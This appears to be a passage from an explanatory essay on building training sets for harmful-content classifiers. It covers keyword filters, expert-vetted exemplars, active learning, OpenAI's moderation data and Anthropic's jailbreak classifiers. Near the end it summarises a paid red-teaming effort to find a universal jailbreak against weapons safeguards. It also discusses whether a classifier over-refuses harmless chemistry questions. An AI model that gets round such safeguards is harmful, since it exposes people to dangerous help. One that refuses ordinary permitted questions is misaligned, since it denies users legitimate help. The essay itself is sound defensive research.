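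The researchers needed labels for millions of tokens and didn't want to get them from a word list, so they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activations into thousands of features that each tend to respond to one kind of text. One language model described each feature in words, another picked out the medical ones, and about 600 remained after a quality check. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. This method is meant to mark the whole phrase "insert the catheter", whereas a keyword search would mark only "catheter".

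The researchers used these labels to train a small linear probe that could process the full training data with little compute. They expected a linear probe to pick up fewer accidental correlations than a fully fine-tuned model. Simplicity alone doesn't guarantee this, since the probes for malicious prompts were also simple classifiers and learned the sentence frame. The training data probably helps more, because medical and non-medical tokens can come from the same document, which makes the document's source and style less useful for telling them apart.

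Rathi and Radford also tried labels that are easier to produce. When they gave every token the label of its whole document or sentence, the resulting classifier was only slightly worse. This is probably because everyday words appear in both medical and non-medical documents, so their wrong labels partly cancel out. In another experiment, they trained a stronger classifier on labels from a weak one. The stronger classifier outperformed the weak one when both worked on tokens, but did worse when both worked on documents. The token results are encouraging for anyone with imperfect labels, though the weak classifier's errors came from a small model, and a keyword search makes more regular errors.

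Removing tokens was also far more effective than removing documents. For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, a developer using unfiltered data could have matched the token-filtered model's performance on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Yet the document classifier had the higher F1, at 0.94 compared with 0.89. Its score was for labelling whole documents rather than single tokens, and a document correctly labelled non-medical can still contain a few medical sentences. As with Anthropic's prompted classifier, F1 was a poor predictor of the filter's effect.

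### When a keyword list is good enough

The Deep Ignorance list seems to have worked much better than the slur lists used for hate speech, and the reasons have little to do with the classifier used with it. Biologists have good reason to use their field's standard terms. The list was also long, and its builders took the terms from papers that experts had already sorted instead of relying on a few people's memory.

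The length of the documents helps as well. Suppose a paper uses ten specialised terms, and each has a 70% chance of being on the list. The chance that fewer than two are listed is

0.3¹⁰ + 10 × 0.7 × 0.3⁹ ≈ 0.00014,

so the list would miss about one such paper in 7,000. A short forum post that uses only two specialised terms would escape whenever either was missing from the list, which would happen 51% of the time. The calculation assumes that each term's chance is independent of the others. A paper from a neighbouring field, or a document in another language, could avoid all the listed terms at once, and so could an author who wanted to get past the filter.

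## Building a training set from expert-vetted examples

The forum moderators could start from whole posts instead of keywords. A specialist in domestic abuse would read posts in full, decide which ones fit the target concept, and use these vetted examples to find more. If she vetted only the query's results, the training set would still leave out the 400 harmful posts that the query missed.

### From a written rule to a training set

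On the forum, the procedure would have six steps.

1. The specialist writes a rule for what counts as harmful. It has to settle cases such as a couple who share their locations by agreement, or an ex-husband who says he is only worried about his children.
2. She reads full posts, with the thread around them, and records a reason for each decision. The posts come from user reports, support workers and a random sample, not from the query.
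3. She sets some exemplars aside for testing before anyone uses the rest.
4. A program ranks the forum's posts by their similarity to the remaining exemplars.
5. She judges the highest-ranked posts. The harmful ones join the positives and become new exemplars, and the harmless ones become matched negatives.
6. The team adds random posts, trains a classifier, and searches again for kinds of harm that the classifier misses.

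A usable definition can be long. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a definition of harassment more than 300 lines long, in which each rule is included because without it some borderline case would be undecided. The annotators' guidelines, the prompts for a language model and the test cases all come from this one definition.

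The recorded reasons help the team find out why two experts disagree. Experts, like classifiers, can overreact to an alarming word such as "spyware", and the reasons show whether they based a decision on the word or on what the author was trying to do.

Setting exemplars aside is difficult because a forum contains many versions of the same question, and all of them have to stay on the same side of the split, as with HaloGuard's pairs. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which covers a classifier for legal communications, splits its themes, templates and phrases into four groups before generating any text. No item or paraphrase appears in more than one group.

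### Four uses of an exemplar

An exemplar can do four jobs, and each can go wrong in its own way.

| Use | What the exemplar contributes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search seed | Leads the experts to similar posts | They find only posts that resemble it |
| Training item | Changes the classifier directly | Its wording becomes a shortcut |
| Example in a prompt | Shows a language model what to flag or write | The model copies its style or subject |
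| Test item | Checks the classifier on a case with a known answer | It stops being a fair test if the team also uses it in training |

Fifty exemplars would make up 0.5% of a 10,000-post training set. A classifier might learn a phrase from so few examples without learning the concept. GPT-2 learned to rely on actors' names planted in 0.3% of its training reviews.

OpenAI ran into this problem when it included test sentences in the training data for its moderation classifier, as *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes. The sentences came from Röttger's work on testing hate-speech classifiers and were written to expose shortcuts. Of the 21 training examples with the phrase "all immigrants", 17 were hateful and 4 were harmless. Because of this imbalance, an early version of the classifier learned to flag the phrase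 on its own.

### Sending people to search

Experts can also look for examples themselves, using a search engine and their knowledge of the subject. *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning* (Attenberg and Provost, 2009) calls this guided learning. Attenberg and Provost did the work at AdSafe Media, a company that helped advertisers avoid web pages with hate speech, pornography and similar content. Between one page in 10,000 and one in 10 million was objectionable, depending on the category.

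One study compared guided learning with random sampling and two kinds of active learning on six text collections, with 20 to 200 negatives for every positive. Guided learning supplied equal numbers of positives and negatives, and the classifiers generally improved much faster with it. When the researchers raised the ratio in one collection to 10,000 negatives for every positive, neither random sampling nor uncertainty sampling, which selects the items for which the model's predictions are least certain, could reliably find a single positive in 10,000 draws.

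On a collection of newsgroup messages, uncertainty sampling worked well at first, then stalled for a long time. The model confidently classified some groups of positives as negative, so the method did not select them until it had used up the uncertain cases. The forum's slang posts would be such a group for a classifier trained on query results.

However, the researchers in these experiments only simulated a searcher, by drawing at random from positives they already had. A random draw includes every kind of positive in proportion, whereas a person with a search engine will find some kinds more easily than others, as Attenberg and Provost acknowledge. Their results therefore show how valuable positives are when they are rare, but not how well people find a representative set.

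In the simulation on newsgroup messages, guided learning was as cost-effective as uncertainty sampling when finding an example cost about eight times as much as labelling one. In practice, the researchers had obtained several hundred objectionable web pages, each at about double the cost of labelling a page, which is well below that break-even point. However, the two figures come from different tasks, and searches probably become more expensive as the easy examples run out.

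Attenberg and Provost had also used phrase filters to find candidates. In their experience, the filters biased the data towards particular kinds of positive much more than human searchers did, because filters are inflexible. The filters biased the test data too, so the usual scores would not reveal the problem. The researchers suggest steering people away from examples that the model already detects. On the forum, the moderators could show the specialist the classifier's score for each post she finds and ask her to keep looking until she finds harmful posts with low scores.

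### The cheapest positives are the ones the query finds

*Active Learning with Unbalanced Classes & Example-Generation Queries* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2018) proposes an algorithm that repeatedly chooses between paying people to search for positive examples and paying them to label items. It estimates the cost per positive of each method and uses the cheapest, giving some preference to methods it has tried less often. For example, if a label costs 3 cents and 2% of items are positive, labelling random items costs $1.50 per positive, ten times as much as paying someone 15 cents to find one.

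They tested the algorithm on news headlines. Crowd workers found 1,000 headlines on the web for each of four topics. The score was the area under a curve of F1 against money spent. Averaged over topics and degrees of imbalance, the algorithm scored 14.3 points higher than Attenberg and Provost's method, which searches first and then switches to active learning.

On the forum, this rule would favour the keyword query. At 50 cents a post, finding a harmful post costs about $2.17 by reading the query's results, while finding one the query misses costs about $1,250 by random labelling. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their rule treats all positives as equally useful. A team worried about shortcuts can't assume that, because one more post about a GPS tracker adds much less than the first post in unfamiliar slang. The moderators would do better to set separate budgets for posts with and without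 query terms.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether matched negatives are worth paying for. The task was to recognise sentences that express a relation between two things, such as a person and their place of death. Workers received 10 cents to change a positive sentence just enough to make it negative. Lin and colleagues compared this with adding random sentences and assuming they were negative, which costs nothing and is nearly always right when positives are rare. With 99 negatives for every positive, the random sentences gave better classifiers for the same money, probably because paying for edits left a training set 40% smaller.

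Matched negatives may still help against shortcuts despite this result, because the test set consisted of ordinary sentences, where telling near-misses apart did little to raise the score. The forum's specialist also gets her matched negatives without extra work, because every harmless post she rejects in step 5 is one.

### Keyword seeds compared with unbiased ones

Starting with a keyword search may do little harm if the later labelled examples are found another way. In *Trade-offs in Sampling and Search for Early-stage Interactive Text Classification*, Levonian, Lee and colleagues (2022) simulated a user who labels 200 Amazon reviews, ten at a time. Five data scientists supplied the search terms. The hardest task was recognising film and television reviews, which made up 6.45% of the reviews. The search terms for this task included "Oscar", "actress" and "movies".

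The simulated user stopped searching after finding two positives. The researchers compared this with no search and with an ideal search that drew equal numbers of positives and negatives at random. The table shows F1 for the film and television task after 200 labels.

| How the system chose the remaining reviews | No search | Keyword search first | Balanced random draw first |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
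| By the model's uncertainty | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| For diversity | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Keyword seeds did at least as well as unbiased ones. The method of choosing the remaining reviews mattered far more than the choice of seeds, and uncertainty sampling more than doubled F1 with either kind. The choice of seeds made almost no difference in the three tasks with more positive examples.

The seeds were a small part of the 200 labels, so the experiment is weak evidence about a training set whose positives all come from a query. Film reviewers also have no reason to avoid the word "movie". Searching made the system's estimates of its performance too optimistic in the early rounds of both product-category tasks, because the estimates came from the same labelled reviews.

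None of these experiments compares classifiers trained on keyword-retrieved and expert-vetted examples obtained with the same budget. The moderators could run that comparison. Labelling the query's results costs $1,300, and if the specialist's judgments cost $5 each, the same money would pay for judgments on 260 posts found without the query. Measuring the difference would cost much more, about $62,000 for a random test sample with 50 positives that the query misses.

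### Letting an exemplar guide the search

A program can do some of the searching that guided learning leaves to people. *Exemplar Guided Active Learning* (Hartford, Leyton-Brown and colleagues, 2020) presents such a method for telling apart the senses of a word. On the internet, "bass" usually refers to sound and rarely to a fish, so random sampling would find few examples of the fish. The method uses a dictionary's sample sentence for each sense as the exemplar.

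The algorithm works as follows:

1. BERT converts the word "bass" in each sentence into 1,024 numbers that reflect its context. It does the same for the exemplars.
2. For each sense that it has not yet found, the algorithm draws sentences for people to label, favouring those close to the exemplar.
3. It estimates how common each sense is, and gives up on a sense once that sense is almost certainly rarer than a chosen threshold.
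4. When it has found an example of every remaining sense, it switches to labelling the sentences that the classifier is least sure about.

If dᵢ is the distance from sentence i to the exemplar, the chance of drawing that sentence is

qᵢ = exp(−dᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/λ),

where λ controls how quickly the chance falls with distance. With three sentences at distances 1, 2 and 5 and λ = 1, the chances are 72%, 27% and 1.3%. To estimate how common a sense is, the algorithm weights each label by 1/(n × qᵢ), where n is the number of sentences. The nearest sentence then counts as 0.46 of a sentence and the farthest as 25. As in the moderators' recall estimate, a single heavily weighted example can change the result a great deal. Hartford and colleagues limit the problem by giving every sentence a minimum chance of selection.

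They compared versions of the algorithm with random sampling and two kinds of uncertainty sampling on 21 words from Reddit comments. When one sense was 200 times as common as the other, the best version was 11 percentage points more accurate after 100 labels than random sampling and 5 points more accurate than uncertainty sampling. It did significantly better on about two thirds of the words and made no difference on the rest. The exemplars still left much room for improvement, since an ideal searcher who could always find the right sense needed fewer than ten labels to do well on "bass" and "bank".

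The exemplar served only as a search seed and never entered the training set. Any gain therefore came from the sentences it led to.

Word senses are an easier problem than the forum's, partly because every sentence contains "bass", so sharing that word can't make one sentence look closer to the exemplar than another. Forum questions don't all share a keyword. With "How do I hide a GPS tracker in my wife's car?" as the exemplar, a similarity search may rank a woman's question about finding a tracker above a man's question about following his wife through a shared account, because the woman's question also mentions a tracker.

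Hartford and colleagues also took the experiment's labels from the subject of each Reddit community, assuming that "bass" meant a fish in a fishing community and a sound in a guitar community. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising the topic. That is reasonable for word senses, but harmful and harmless posts on the forum share a topic.

### Growing a self-harm classifier from four queries

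Search engines show a helpline number when a query suggests that someone may harm themselves. In *Building Effective Query Classifiers* (2015), KhudaBukhsh, Bennett and White used this problem to study how a classifier can grow from a few examples. They started from four queries that clearly expressed suicidal intent. They chose these queries themselves, without expert vetting, and call the choice quite arbitrary, but expanding the set would work the same way with better examples.

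They first collected the search engine's suggested queries for each seed, then collected the suggestions for those queries, and repeated the step once more. This produced 662 queries. Three people labelled 390 of them positive and 259 negative, and could not settle the other 13. Some positives, such as the title of a book about assisted suicide, shared no telling words with the seeds.

The researchers then used four methods to find more queries in the search engine's logs, taking 600 from each. They spread each sample evenly across an early classifier's range of scores and across common and uncommon queries.

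| Link to the 662 queries | Positives among 600 |
|---|---|
| Same person, same search session | 128 |
| At least three words in a row in common | 25 |
| At least two words in a row in common | 15 |
| None (random queries) | 1 |

Selecting queries by shared session worked much better than selecting them by shared words. People with a particular intention tend to search for related things within a few minutes, however they phrase them. Selecting by shared words also picked up unrelated queries such as "painless easy ways to kill mold". The exact advantage over random sampling is unknown because the random sample contained only one positive.

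Training on most of these additional queries raised recall on the rest from 29% to 58% and precision from 69% to 73%. The recall figures are consistent with a test set of 38 positives, of which the first classifier found 11 and the second 22. The test queries came from the same four samples as the additional training queries, which favoured the second classifier. The increase is still large enough that the suggested queries alone probably covered too narrow a range.

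The forum's equivalent of a search session is a thread or an author's history. If a regular uses slang to advise one man, the regular's other posts may contain more advice in slang, and the moderators can look through them without relying on any particular word. They should limit how many posts they take from each author, though, to avoid the author skew in Waseem and Hovy's dataset.

### Overlearned phrases at OpenAI

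A team can also start with imperfect data and correct the classifier as they find its mistakes. Markov and colleagues did this for OpenAI's moderation system, where the target content was rare. Only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats.

To find more, they ran the current classifier on a large random sample of real traffic and chose items for labelling, some at random, some from those with high scores, and some from those the classifier was least sure about. About 40% of the chosen items were undesirable in some way, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. For self-harm, the share rose from 0.09% to 1.85%. Keeping some random items matters because the other two methods can miss harmful text that the classifier confidently passes.

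OpenAI's check on its annotators had a similar gap. For each category, auditors judged ten items that annotators had labelled undesirable and ten that the model had scored above 50%. When nearly everything is harmless, this is much more informative than checking random items. But it misses harmful posts that both the annotators and the model judged harmless, and off-query positives are likely to be among them.

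To find overlearned phrases, the researchers removed word pieces from each training example until the classifier's score fell below 0.8. This cut the average example from 722 characters to 16. The remaining text showed which words had driven the score. In one example, a slur typed with spaces between its letters was reduced to its last two letters.

The researchers judged about 97% of the remaining fragments to be unsafe, partly by comparing them with other moderation services and lists of keywords. They took this as a sign that the model was mostly using the right features. But a classifier that had learned nothing except slurs would also pass this check almost perfectly, because only slurs would remain. The method is good at finding innocent words that a classifier treats as harmful, such as "immigrants", but it can't show whether a classifier relies too much on words that really are offensive.

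People who tried to provoke errors also found that the classifier gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because many of its hateful examples came from datasets of tweets.

### Adding examples to correct a phrase

OpenAI usually corrected such errors by writing examples in which the suspicious phrase was harmless. An early version of the classifier had flagged "black women." as hateful, so the researchers filled in templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket. After that, neither the insult nor the word "black" alone was enough to predict the label.

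Adding 69,000 such invented, curated examples raised the hate score on real traffic from 0.417 to 0.551, but lowered the score for severe violence from 0.165 to 0.093. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to the average precision used in the Nigerian tests. Adding 60,000 labelled examples from real traffic, where the classifier would run, then raised the hate score to 0.843, a larger gain than the invented examples gave.

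For self-harm, the team had so few examples that it asked GPT-3 to write some. The published prompt specifies a narrator and a type of text, requires an unrelated word such as "camera" and forbids the phrase "self harm". This is a direct way to produce positive examples that a search for that phrase would miss. People then decided which of the generated texts counted as harmful.

The researchers generated twice as many examples as they already had and, instead of labelling them, assumed each was harmful or harmless based on the prompt. This lowered performance. They suspect that wrong labels confused the model, because earlier studies that found a benefit mostly started with very little data.

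### From written policy to synthetic examples

A few years later, Anthropic trained classifiers largely on generated text to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a language model's safeguards (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The researchers were most concerned about a single strategy that would work on nearly every question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

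The process starts from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The published example for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers then made the training data in four steps:

1. A language model without the usual refusals wrote questions covering the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers.
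2. Another model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
3. The team translated, paraphrased and disguised the examples, including with known jailbreaks.
4. A model invented new attacks, and the team added ordinary harmless questions and answers from contractors.

This method relies largely on a written rule where others rely on exemplars. When a new threat appears, the team can add a category and generate examples without waiting to find real ones. The permitted categories also supply harmless text on the same broad subject, but the harmful and harmless examples seem less closely matched than HaloGuard's pairs, since a school chemistry lesson and a request about restricted chemicals differ in vocabulary as well as purpose.

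To test an early version of the classifier, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for one. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. This is a much harder test than held-out examples from the same generator, because the testers were offered money to find harmful requests that the classifier missed.

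The classifier was hard for the paid attackers to get round, but that does not show it had learned the concept, because one that had learned only the topic would also be hard to get round. The early version did refuse many more harmless requests than later ones. A later version, trained to block chemical-weapons information, added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals on real traffic. In automated tests, which did not involve the paid attackers, the system refused over 95% of new jailbreak attempts with this version, compared with 14% without it.

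An increase of only 0.38 percentage points in the overall refusal rate could still mean that the classifier is reacting to keywords. If one conversation in 100 were about chemistry and all the extra refusals fell on those conversations, the classifier would be refusing 38% of them. The real figure is probably much lower, but an average over all traffic can't rule this out. A contrast test with harmless chemistry questions could rule it out or confirm it.

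Sharma and colleagues note that the same data could train a probe. Doing so would usefully repeat Wang and colleagues' experiment, in which the probes learned to tell sources apart.

Generated text can bring back this difference in sources. The same model writes both the harmful and the harmless examples, so its style alone should not reveal the label. But the contractors' questions and answers are all harmless, and if people wrote them, the classifier may learn to treat a human style as weak evidence that a text is safe. That would be a problem because real attackers also write like people. The paid attackers tested for this problem to some extent, but automated tests made of generated text would not.

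### Harm that no exemplar resembles

If the specialist's examples were a random sample of harmful posts, the moderators could calculate the chance that they miss a given kind of harmful post. For a kind that makes up a share s of harmful posts, the chance that n examples include none is (1 − s)ⁿ. With 50 examples, that is 8% for a kind that makes up 5% of harmful posts and 36% for one that makes up 2%.

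Exemplars are rarely a random sample. User reports come from people who object to a post, but the slang posts may appear in threads where every reader approves. Nobody reports those posts, so they can't become exemplars through reports, and they couldn't match the query either.

Asking the specialist to write examples from memory creates another gap. She would probably use her profession's terms, such as "stalkerware" or "coercive control", which an abuser has little reason to use about himself. Several specialists with the same training would tend to omit the same things. They could also forget obvious cases, as participants did in King and colleagues' keyword experiment, so experts may be better at judging existing posts than at inventing examples.

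The moderators can check whether a similarity search is finding harmful posts beyond those that match the query by measuring what share of the harmful posts it returns contain no query term. On the whole forum, 40% of harmful posts contain none. If the share in the search results is only 5%, the search is mostly finding posts that share the exemplars' vocabulary, and the specialist should use the harmful posts without query terms as the next seeds.

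To find a kind of harm that nobody has thought of, the moderators still need random posts. If 300 of the forum's million posts are harmful posts in unfamiliar slang, a random sample of 10,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Labelling the sample would cost $5,000 at 50 cents a post, but ordinary annotators would probably mark the slang posts as harmless, so someone who knows the slang has to read the sample, which will cost more. Once that person recognises one such post, the moderators can use it as an exemplar in a search, which may find many of the other 299.
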